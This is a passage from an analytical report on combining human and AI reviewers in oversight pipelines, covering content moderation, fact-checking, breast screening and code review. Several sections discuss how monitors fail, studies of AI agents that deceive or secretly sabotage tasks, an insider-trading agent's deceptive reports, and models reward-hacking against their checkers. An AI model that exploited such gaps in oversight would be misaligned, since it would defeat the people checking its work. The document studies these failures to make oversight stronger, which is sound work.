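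The corrected total is $c_{mis}M+c_{rev}(E+U)$. In this test, an uncaught error costs about 85 cents and a review about 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone cost about \$80. With the roughly 50 uncaught errors, the total is about \$120, only slightly less than the \$127 cost of trusting every verdict. The method still costs much less than the simpler one, whose reviews alone would cost about \$180. It would save more on a platform where errors cost more relative to reviews.

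Both versions of the formula assume that the human reviewer corrects every wrong verdict. The method predicts where the AI will fail but not whether a person would do better, so moderators may also get some of the escalated posts wrong. Learning to defer, described earlier, avoids this problem by taking the person's errors into account.

Results were mixed on a harder set of short videos in 12 languages. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 45 of about 300 verdicts were wrong, but the method escalated only 20 verdicts, so at least 25 errors went unreviewed. These models are now old, but a platform should still test escalation separately in each language.

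The "policy unclear" code is a useful idea for contested cases. Bachar and colleagues suggest using those answers to improve the policy and sending posts with too little evidence to senior reviewers. However, the models chose an inconclusive code in fewer than 5% of cases, so these codes would flag only a small share of posts.

An older method, conditional delegation, lets people decide in advance when to trust the model. They write rules, often based on keywords, to identify the comments on which it is reliable. Lai and colleagues proposed the method in 2022 and tested it in a randomised experiment on online comments. Suppose a model flags 1,000 comments and is right about 700. If 400 of the flagged comments match the rules and the model is right about 380 of those, it can remove all 400 without review at 95% precision. Moderators then check the other 600, which include 320 real violations.

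Lai and colleagues found that such rules could perform better than the model alone. Moderators can also read and change the rules, which they can't do with a learned score. A platform could use similar rules, but only for blind spots it already knows about. For example, it could require a second look whenever the AI flags a coded phrase that moderators tend to let through.

### Whose judgement defines a missed violation?

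A platform needs examples of violations that moderators missed before it can train or score an AI on them. Appeals are a poor source because they mostly expose wrongful removals. heise reports that Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals, so the models may also have learned those reviewers' mistakes.

User reports that moderators rejected are a better place to look for missed violations. Harrison Dupré writes that Futurism found Meta had left up AI-generated videos of child abuse after users reported them. Users also report posts they merely dislike, so someone still has to recheck each rejected report.

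A panel of policy experts could do this more carefully than a moderator with a long queue. But a panel of the platform's staff would apply the platform's interpretation of its rules, including its view of legal and commercial risk. This is why Barnoy argues that professional moderators' decisions aren't a neutral standard. Members of the Oversight Board would probably give more weight to human rights and might reach different verdicts on the same posts.

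Experts may also miss violations that depend on coded language. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, explains that some users use a juice box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" and "Jews" sound similar. Its example is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with a caption combining "6 million" and the emoji. Most moderators would recognise that video as hateful without knowing the code, but they could easily overlook the same emoji in an ordinary comment.

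Affected communities are often the best source for what a code means, but that doesn't mean they alone should decide which posts are removed. CyberWell exists to push for stronger enforcement, and a group worried about censorship might accept its explanation of the emoji but disagree about which posts to remove. A platform could ask the community to explain the meaning and then have a separate panel apply the policy.

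Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a written policy can't replace this process, because moderators discuss difficult cases and communities' norms change. Their paper contains no experiment, and their conclusion that AI should only assist human decisions seems too strong for obvious spam or scams. Their warning that community members lose expertise if they stop moderating is more convincing. A platform that automated most of its reviews might then struggle to find people who could recognise new codes and keep the collection up to date.

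The collection should include only posts that independent judges agree broke the policy, once they have seen the context and an explanation of any coded language. Contested posts belong in a separate set, with the judges' votes recorded, so that siding with one group doesn't count as a rescue. None of Barnoy's ten comments would qualify as a clear violation if users were the judges. Only 55% of users voted to remove the comment with the most removal votes, and both the AI and the moderator had let it through.

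## When people check AI outputs, can human and AI verdicts be combined?

Some questions about AI outputs, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a robot's plan is dangerous, have more settled answers than most moderation disputes. Three linked studies, each led or co-led by Rishub Jain, used such questions to test two ways of combining human and AI verdicts. Routing collects the verdicts separately and chooses one for each case. Assistance shows people material from the AI before they judge.

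### Handing over the cases where the AI is unsure

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given users, and used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the reference standard. Their AI rater, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

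The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of online raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Letting people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with about 30 more sentences judged correctly.

Routing worked because the AI was wrong more often when its confidence was low. Judging from the figures, these 280 sentences made up 15% of the total but contained nearly half of the AI's errors. People were also less accurate on them, but their accuracy fell less than the AI's. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain is probably a little too high. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

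This design uses people to correct the AI, so it provides less evidence about how well the AI would correct people. The two accuracies imply only that the AI was right on at least 37% of the sentences people got wrong, and the true figure could be much higher.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tried to make people more accurate on the 280 difficult sentences. They compared nine forms of AI assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 raters for each. Individual raters were right 67.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. None of the other eight forms, most of which included the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence, produced a significant improvement.

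Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's own verdict was right shows why. Where it was right, the quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than those without assistance.

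A quotation can be accurate and relevant even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who see only the quotations still have to reach their own verdict, whereas they could just accept the AI's verdict if they saw it.

In a further round, the majority vote of raters with quotations was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this gain may come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual raters without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start. By then the quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the fullest assistance, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. But routing still raised accuracy to 90.3%.

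### A wider range of tasks

The gain from routing nearly disappeared when Xu and colleagues tested routing on a more varied set of 1,886 questions, some of them about deception. Routing added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy of 68.9%, or about four more correct answers on 952 test questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't establish whether routing helped.

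Always choosing the right answer when either the people or the AI had it would have gained 8.9 points, the share of questions on which only people were right. The routing rules achieved almost none of this gain because they kept the AI's answer on at least 93% of questions and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

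The same figures give a rough rescue rate, meaning how often the AI was right when the human raters' majority vote was wrong. The vote was right on 49.9% of the test questions, so the vote and the AI were both right on about 41%, and the AI alone was right on about 28%. That means the AI was right on about 56% of the questions the vote got wrong, compared with 82% of those the vote got right.

Xu and colleagues also tested assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. People mostly adopted the AI's correct answers rather than learning to spot its mistakes.

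In another form of assistance, the AI split each question into smaller ones, asked people about the parts where it was unsure, and combined the answers into a verdict. This helped with long documents but failed on all 17 deception questions. Unassisted raters had answered nine of those correctly by majority vote. The AI had split the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, into smaller questions and never asked whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

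### How often is the AI right when people are wrong?

Shi and colleagues drew their 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks include judging whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI system's message is deceptive and whether an AI agent is secretly sabotaging its task. The 416 online raters gave 35,613 judgements. Each panel had three raters, and their most common answer counted as the panel's verdict.

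Unassisted panels were right on 62.5% of the items and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 65.3%. Someone who always picked the correct verdict when either the panel or the model gave one would have been right on 78.0%. The four cells, as shares of all items, are as follows.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **Panel wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The bottom row gives the rescue rate of about 41% (15.5 out of 37.5). On the items the panels got right, Sonnet was right 49.8 times out of 62.5, or about 80%. Its overall accuracy is the average of these two rates, weighted by how often the panels were right and wrong:

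$$0.625\times0.80+0.375\times0.41\approx0.65$$

The 65.3% figure therefore overstates Sonnet's value as a check on people. It is weighted mostly towards items the panels had already judged correctly, and about three quarters of Sonnet's correct verdicts only repeat a correct human one. An organisation that expected Sonnet to correct 65 of every 100 human errors would see at most 41 corrected. It would also have to handle cases where Sonnet contradicts a correct panel. When exactly one of the two was right, it was Sonnet only 55% of the time.

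Shi and colleagues start from the AI's verdict and ask when a person should overrule it. They call the 12.7% cell, where only the person is right, the "opportunity", and the 15.5% cell, where only the AI is right, the "risk", because the person could overrule a correct verdict. If people give the first verdict and the AI checks it, the labels swap, because the AI could then correct people's errors in the 15.5% cell and overrule their correct verdicts in the 12.7% cell.

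Google's Gemini 3 Flash was about 63% accurate, slightly less than Sonnet, and was right on about 38% of the cases the panels got wrong. Overall accuracy and rescue rate rank the two models the same way, as they mostly did in code review.

The ranking can change on a particular task. In one group of household robot tasks, the panels correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted. Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that the panels accepted, while Gemini refused eight, so Gemini was the better check on people. An evaluator could have guessed this without a rescue rate, because Gemini was also more accurate on the robot tasks overall. But average accuracy across all eight datasets would have favoured Sonnet.

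In another group of items, an AI trading agent reported to its manager after receiving insider tips. Sonnet flagged four deceptive reports that the panels had missed, but it also flagged 31 honest ones that the panels had cleared. Someone investigating these disagreements would read about nine reports for each deception found. Gemini also caught four deceptive reports that the panels had missed but flagged only 21 honest ones that they had cleared, or about six reports to read for each deception.

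The 41% figure is unlikely to hold everywhere. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they rejected some tests of AI misbehaviour because the model scored above 95%. Rescue rates on those easier tests could be much higher. Expert reviewers would make different mistakes from online raters, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

The reference standard is also doubtful for some items. In 800 of them, raters had to guess which of two replies a user had preferred, without seeing the earlier conversation. The gap between 80% and 41% is more likely to hold in other settings than either number, since Xu and colleagues' data show a similar gap with another model and a different mix of tasks.

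### Assistance that spreads the AI's errors

Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance adapted from the previous study. In the first, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage raters from simply following the AI. In the second, Gemini split the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

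The panels' overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. But their accuracy on the AI's errors dropped sharply.

| Panel accuracy | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| On items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| On items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

When the models were right, the panels' accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. These gains largely offset the losses, so an organisation tracking only average accuracy would hardly notice that its reviewers were catching far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

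For example, an assistant told a user that people of their "demographic trend" were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which presumed that the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters judged this deceptive. With Sonnet's suggestions, two of three raters judged it honest, although the correct answer was among the options.

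On deception items where Sonnet's favoured answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, so they may have found its argument for the wrong answer more convincing. Gemini's subtasks often left raters little to do. On cultural knowledge questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtask answers itself.

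A model that has already assisted a panel is also less useful for checking the panel's verdicts afterwards. The published figures imply that Sonnet was right on about 28% of the errors panels made after seeing its suggestions, compared with 41% of their unassisted errors. For Gemini, the rate fell from about 38% to 19%. The share of items that both Sonnet and the panel got wrong rose from 22.0% to about 27.6%, and even a perfect method of choosing between their verdicts can't correct those errors.

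These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study, and their records don't establish that they assigned raters at random, so differences between the raters may explain part of the change. On some factual questions, the assistant also lacked the web search that the separately tested model could use, which may be why Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26 points. Still, accuracy on the AI's errors fell by similar amounts with two different methods, and a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues found that wrong AI advice also misled physicians.

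### Why routing gained so little

Routing could in principle have avoided this problem by using the unassisted verdicts. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, method of adjusting confidence and human-AI pairing. For each combination, they reported the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favors routing. Even so, the results averaged 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

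That comparison is also demanding, because nobody knows in advance whether people or the AI will do better on a dataset. When the researchers pooled all the test items and measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, the best routing rule raised accuracy from 67.0% with Sonnet alone to 68.0%. Perfect routing would have reached 79.1%, so the rule gained about one of the 12 points available.

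Calibrated confidence isn't necessarily useful for routing. Suppose a model is right on 65% of items and reports 65% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Another model might report 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would find every error.

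Routing depends on telling right answers from wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. A common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, Gemini's scored 0.68, and agreement among the human raters scored 0.64. Rescaling the models' confidence made it better calibrated on average but didn't reliably improve discrimination.

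Confident AI errors are especially hard to route to human reviewers. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where the human panel was right. A rule that accepts consistent answers would keep all 39 errors. Some of the rules that Shi and colleagues fitted to past data barely used human verdicts. One always used Gemini's verdict, so it was wrong on all 418 test items that only the panel got right.

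Even when a warning reliably shows that the AI is unsure, people may not do better. On cultural questions where Sonnet's repeated answers varied, only the panel was right 33 times and only Sonnet was right 17 times. On reasoning puzzles, only the panel was right 11 times and only Sonnet 17 times. A router therefore has to distinguish between these kinds of uncertainty, and training one on records of who was right gave inconsistent gains.

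Sometimes the content of an answer is a better guide than confidence. The cultural questions asked raters to mark each of four statements true or false, and Sonnet often erred by marking several as true. Switching to the panel's answer whenever Sonnet did this would have corrected 96 errors and introduced 23, a gain of about 6 points on that dataset, compared with 1.5 for the best of the main routing rules. But this rule was devised after seeing the results, and it works because nearly all of these questions happened to have exactly one true statement.

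If people give the first verdict, a router instead needs to predict when they will be wrong. Shi and colleagues trained a small model to do this on Xu and colleagues' questions. Its AUROC was 0.61, only modestly better than chance, and 0.65 on the safety questions. The training set had only 348 items, so more data might improve the model. For now, it is much easier to know that people make many errors on some kind of task than to know which of their verdicts to distrust.

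### Earlier experiments on human-AI teams

The results for assistance fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

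The human-AI combination beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was more accurate. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. The difference may be because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

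This meta-analysis is mostly evidence about assistance, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Its results would lead us to expect a loss when the AI is more accurate than people overall, as Jain and colleagues' AI was. Routing produced a gain in their case because people decided only the cases where they were better than the AI. Routing and assistance therefore need separate tests.

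The typical experiment also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions where participants learned the correct answers. The typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice.

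When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment varied only feedback, so Berger and colleagues treat the link between feedback and better performance as tentative.

People who check AI outputs may rarely find out whether they were right, so an organisation would have to supply that feedback, perhaps by telling reviewers about seeded errors they missed. It should first test how feedback affects reviewers, because in the search experiments described earlier, participants were more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback.

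## How should an oversight pipeline use such a reviewer, and how can it fail?

Suppose a coding agent writes a page that lets customers download their invoices but doesn't check that an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. The page works when customers use it as intended, so a hurried programmer could easily approve the change. An automated reviewer that looks for security flaws would probably flag it. Whether the flag prevents harm depends on how the pipeline handles it.

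### One change, step by step

A programmer reviews the change and records a verdict before seeing anything from the automated reviewer. Otherwise the programmer may adopt the AI's mistakes, as Shi and colleagues' panels apparently did, and the organisation would lose the unaided verdicts it needs to calculate a rescue rate. This order also withholds the AI's good advice at this step, so the pipeline has to make up for that later by acting on flags.

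In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second of two readers made the final decision, which was correct in 85.0% of cases when a radiologist had read first and 80.8% when an AI had. The AI was much less accurate on its own than the radiologists (74.0% against 84.5%), so the results suggest that a second reader won't fully make up for a poor first one. Because of that difference in accuracy, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

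The automated reviewer checks the change without seeing the programmer's approval, because language models tend to repeat a human answer that is in their input. Running both reviews in parallel works equally well and saves time.

If the human and automated reviewers disagree, the change goes to a second programmer who had no part in the first review. Amoei and colleagues recommend this for hospitals, because always siding with one reviewer would erode the independence that the hospital measured. A complementary reviewer creates more work for the second programmer because it disagrees with the person more often. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the person disagrees with A on 59 and with B on 103. An organisation could cut the 103 second reviews to 69 by letting the first person's rejections stand, which is reasonable if that person rarely rejects sound work.

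The second programmer should see the suspect lines and the question about them, because someone with the same training who reads the whole change unaided will probably overlook the missing check too. But the pipeline can leave out who raised the question and how confident they were. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, quotations helped people, but the AI's wrong verdicts misled them. The same may hold for code.

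If both reviewers approve a change, it goes ahead, but the pipeline sends a random sample of these changes for a more thorough check. Amoei and colleagues also want extra checks on rare or high-stakes cases, and on AI answers that change from one run to the next. These targeted checks probably find more faults per hour, but the organisation should count those faults separately, because only the random sample gives a fair estimate of how many faults remain.

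### When people reject correct flags

In the example, A flags 12 of the faults the person missed and B flags 24. If the person accepts a share *a* of these correct flags, the person catches 70 + 12*a* faults with A and 70 + 24*a* with B. Accepting half of the flags brings the totals to 76 with A and 82 with B, compared with 82 and 94 if the person accepts them all. The 76 faults caught with A are fewer than the 80 that A flags alone.

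Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured something close to *a* in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took old scans of about 45,600 women from two London screening centres and replaced the second radiologist's verdict with the verdict of Google's AI. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated, making the final decision on disputed cases and, at one centre, on all recalls. The published percentages imply the following counts.

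| Cancers | Flagged by the first reader or the AI | Still recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 349 | 325 (93%) |
| Found between screenings | 44 | 12 (27%) |
| Found at the next screening | 80 | 19 (24%) |

Arbitrators kept nearly all the flags on cancers that radiologists had originally found, but only about a quarter of the flags on cancers that the original screening had missed. At that rate, the pair with A would catch 73 faults and the pair with B would catch 76, so most of B's advantage would disappear.

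The arbitrators had reason to doubt some of the 93 correct AI recalls they overruled. Researchers knew the tumour's location in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI hadn't marked the right place. In another 24, it had marked only the tumour, so those flags deserved more attention than they got. Arbitration also removed most of the false alarms, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. An organisation that simply told its staff to accept more flags would lose some of that benefit. It is safer to have the automated reviewer mark faults more precisely and explain them better.

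### What false alarms cost

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* shows how much work an extra reviewer can create. At six German screening sites, two radiologists read each of 15,356 women's scans without seeing the AI's score, and any scan with the top score went to a consensus conference. The AI picked out 10 cancers beyond the 105 that the radiologists had. It also sent 861 more cases to the conference and led to 149 more recalls, or about 86 discussions and 15 recalls for each extra cancer.

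Using AI to replace a human reader, rather than as an extra reader, saves time, but arbitrating the additional disagreements uses up some of it. In Warren and colleagues' study, human readings fell by half and arbitrations rose by 53%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that using AI as the second reader would cut total reading time by 32.1%, even though arbitration readings would rise by 60.3%.

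A lower flagging threshold for the kinds of fault people often miss would direct this effort to where it helps most. The flagging rule derived earlier needs one more term for this, the share *a* of correct flags that people accept:

$$p\,m\,a>c\,(1-p)$$

The other terms are the chance *p* of a fault, the share *m* of such faults that people miss, and the relative harm *c* of a false alarm. In the earlier example, the threshold was about 8% for a kind of fault that people miss 60% of the time. If people accept only a quarter of the correct flags, the threshold rises to 25%. Lower thresholds are therefore of little use until people act on the flags.

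The German researchers tried different thresholds for different findings. They dropped flags based only on weak calcifications, none of which had turned out to be cancer, and added masses with the second-highest score. The AI would then have flagged 107 of the 115 known cancers instead of 102, while flagging 536 more cases. But radiologists had already found all five additional cancers, so the higher recall doesn't show that the new thresholds would lead to more rescues. The researchers also chose the thresholds after seeing the results. An organisation should set its thresholds using faults that its staff missed, and test them on new cases.

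Asking a language model to review more carefully is a poor substitute for adjusting the threshold at which it flags errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more often, or defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation.

### When people stop looking

If the person approves everything unread, B alone misses 40 of the 100 faults. The counts in the example imply that running a general reviewer like A alongside B would catch at least 92. When the person reads carefully, adding A to B catches at most 6 more faults and could double the false alarms. A is therefore mostly a backup, and an organisation could run it only when missed seeded errors or very short review times suggest that people have stopped reading.

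People may also keep reading but search less because they expect the AI to catch what they miss. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares radiologists' readings of 758 scans, half of them with cancer. Without AI, they flagged 84% of the cancers and correctly passed 67% of the healthy scans. With AI support, they flagged 78% and passed 85%, which was closer to the AI's own 69% and 96%. This was probably an improvement overall, given how many false alarms the radiologists had been raising, but they flagged 23 fewer cancers.

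Relying on AI might also make people worse at working without it. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) discuss a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. However, only 19 doctors took part, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per procedure didn't fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues consider aviation the better-established case. Automation there left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next, and reviewing depends heavily on that kind of judgement.

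Such a decline does more harm when the reviewer is specialised. Suppose people start to overlook a random tenth of the faults they used to catch, but still accept every correct flag. The pair with B loses three or four faults, while the pair with A loses almost none. If people accept only half the correct flags, B's benefit disappears once they overlook about 23% of the faults they used to catch.

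Recording the human verdict first helps, but people may still relax if they know a second check always follows. An organisation can skip the automated review for a random share of low-risk cases, without announcing which ones, and plant known errors in them to see whether people are catching a smaller share of errors on their own.

### When the blind spots move

Amoei and colleagues use the term "complementarity drift" when a model's errors shift towards the cases that people also get wrong, or when people learn to defer to the model. The work being reviewed can also change. At Meta, the lines of code per human-submitted change roughly doubled in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. A reviewer fitted to the faults people missed in short, human-written changes may check for the wrong faults in long, AI-written ones.

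The remedy is to keep calculating the four cells from samples of current work. Amoei and colleagues would treat it as a warning if joint errors rose or if the model caught fewer human errors. They also want a new audit after any major model update, and named people with the authority to pause the tool. Keeping up with these audits will be hardest where the vendor updates the model often.

The second warning sign can mislead, because people can learn from flags. If programmers start checking who owns an invoice after B has flagged the omission a few times, B will have fewer such faults to rescue. Its rescue count could fall from 24 to 10 while the pipeline catches as many faults as before. The rescue rate might fall too, because the faults people still miss may be the ones B is worst at catching. The organisation should compare both figures with the total number of faults that get through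 before it concludes that B has become a worse partner.

### When both reviewers miss the fault

To catch a fault that neither reviewer noticed, the pipeline needs a different kind of check, because adjusting thresholds or accepting more flags won't catch it. For the invoice page, a programmer can write a test that logs in as one customer and requests another customer's invoice. If the test downloads the invoice, the change is faulty, however convincing the code looks. Where no such test exists, releasing a change to a few users first and keeping a quick way to undo it limits the damage.

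Adding another AI reviewer is easier than writing tests but less dependable. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that an AI model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, leaving 65 errors that neither found. Using two different models wasn't significantly better than running GPT-5.4 twice, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. The percentages are rough because software matched the findings to the planted errors without a human check.

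### Errors that AI models share

When an AI produced the work, an automated reviewer that shares that AI's misconceptions will approve the resulting mistakes, even if it complements the human reviewer well.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models are with

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{exp}$ is how often they would agree if they erred independently, with their accuracy unchanged. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of answers, because both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.16 divided by 0.32, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every answer.

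Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

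Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models on one leaderboard both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

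These results come from exam questions and forecasts, and mostly from models that have since been replaced. Noticing a flaw in finished work may be easier than avoiding it while doing the work. Even so, an organisation should calculate the rescue rate separately for each model whose work it checks. Even Monperrus accepts that a writer and reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots.

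### One vendor's model reviewing another's code

Choosing a reviewer from a different company doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 solved 116 programming problems and reviewed their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final program, which could be the original. The table gives the share of final programs that passed the hidden tests.

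| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex had 33 failing drafts. Claude fixed 26 of them, and Codex fixed 21 when it reviewed its own work. Many of Codex's failures were therefore lapses that a second look could catch. Claude had only 10 failing drafts, and each reviewer fixed 3 of them. But Codex also broke 13 of Claude's working programs, in one case by replacing a correct solution with a different method that failed.

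The most likely explanation is that review helped when the reviewer was at least as capable as the writer. The experiment can't separate capability from the effect of using a different vendor, because it included only one model from each vendor. The damage also depended on letting the reviewer replace the program without anyone checking. If the reviewer had only been able to raise flags, Codex's mistaken objections would have taken up someone's time, but a person or a test could have kept the working version.

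### Training a model against its reviewer

A developer may want to reward a model whenever its work passes review. Like training on human approval, this can favour the faults that reviewers miss.

If training removed 90% of the faults that the person or B would catch and doubled the number that both miss, the 1,000 outputs would contain about 21 faults instead of 100. Reviewers would reject far fewer outputs, so someone watching only the rejections would see a great improvement, but 12 faults would get through instead of 6.

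*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses this problem for models trained on rewards from an automatic checker. Rewards can rise while the checker wrongly approves a growing share of outputs, and the training records can't reveal this if the checker's verdicts are the only evidence of correctness. The pattern of the reviewer's errors matters as well as their number. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that training monitors with random errors performed at least as well as monitors that were equally or more accurate but whose errors followed a pattern.

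Developers should therefore not use the reviewer that guards deployment in training. They should also give it a different threshold, as OpenAI recommends. A separate reviewer may still share blind spots with the training one, so developers also need to check a sample of approved outputs with tests or experts whose verdicts never affect the reward.

### Meta's system for skipping human review

Some organisations now let automated checks approve a change without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which decides whether to approve low-risk and moderately complex changes in this way.

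RADAR first excludes certain code, such as open-source projects and files subject to financial reporting rules. A model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause a production incident. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes can continue, while the limit is 20% or 50% for most automated sources, depending on their record. A language model then reads the code, and the change can continue only if the model places every edit in a safe category and reports confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Automated builds and tests also check the change. Simple mechanical edits can skip the language model if people have approved the tool that makes them.

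By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Engineers later undid the merged changes a third as often as others, and the merged changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the usual rate. This is good evidence that RADAR can identify safe changes, but it isn't evidence that RADAR catches as many faults as people do, because the comparison group contains the riskier changes that RADAR sent to people.

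Meta also doubled the limit for some changes, from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety didn't suffer, but they give only overall incident rates, not separate rates for before and after the increase.

According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer had detected none of them. If human reviewers would also have missed the faults behind RADAR's incidents, dropping human review did no harm in those cases. But the experts judged in hindsight, and their judgement leaves out faults that never caused an incident.

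A direct test would be for people to review a random sample of the changes RADAR approves. One percent of the merged changes would have been about 3,300. The sample should include edits that look harmless, because RADAR's safe categories include documentation, and an instruction file for coding agents can easily be mistaken for documentation unless a separate rule excludes it.

### What a pipeline should publish

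Outsiders could judge a pipeline by five figures: overall recall, the rescue rate, joint misses, false alarms and the acceptance of correct flags. The table gives these and the recall of the whole pipeline for the example of 1,000 outputs, assuming that people accept half the correct flags on faults they had missed.

| | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer's overall recall | 80% | 60% |
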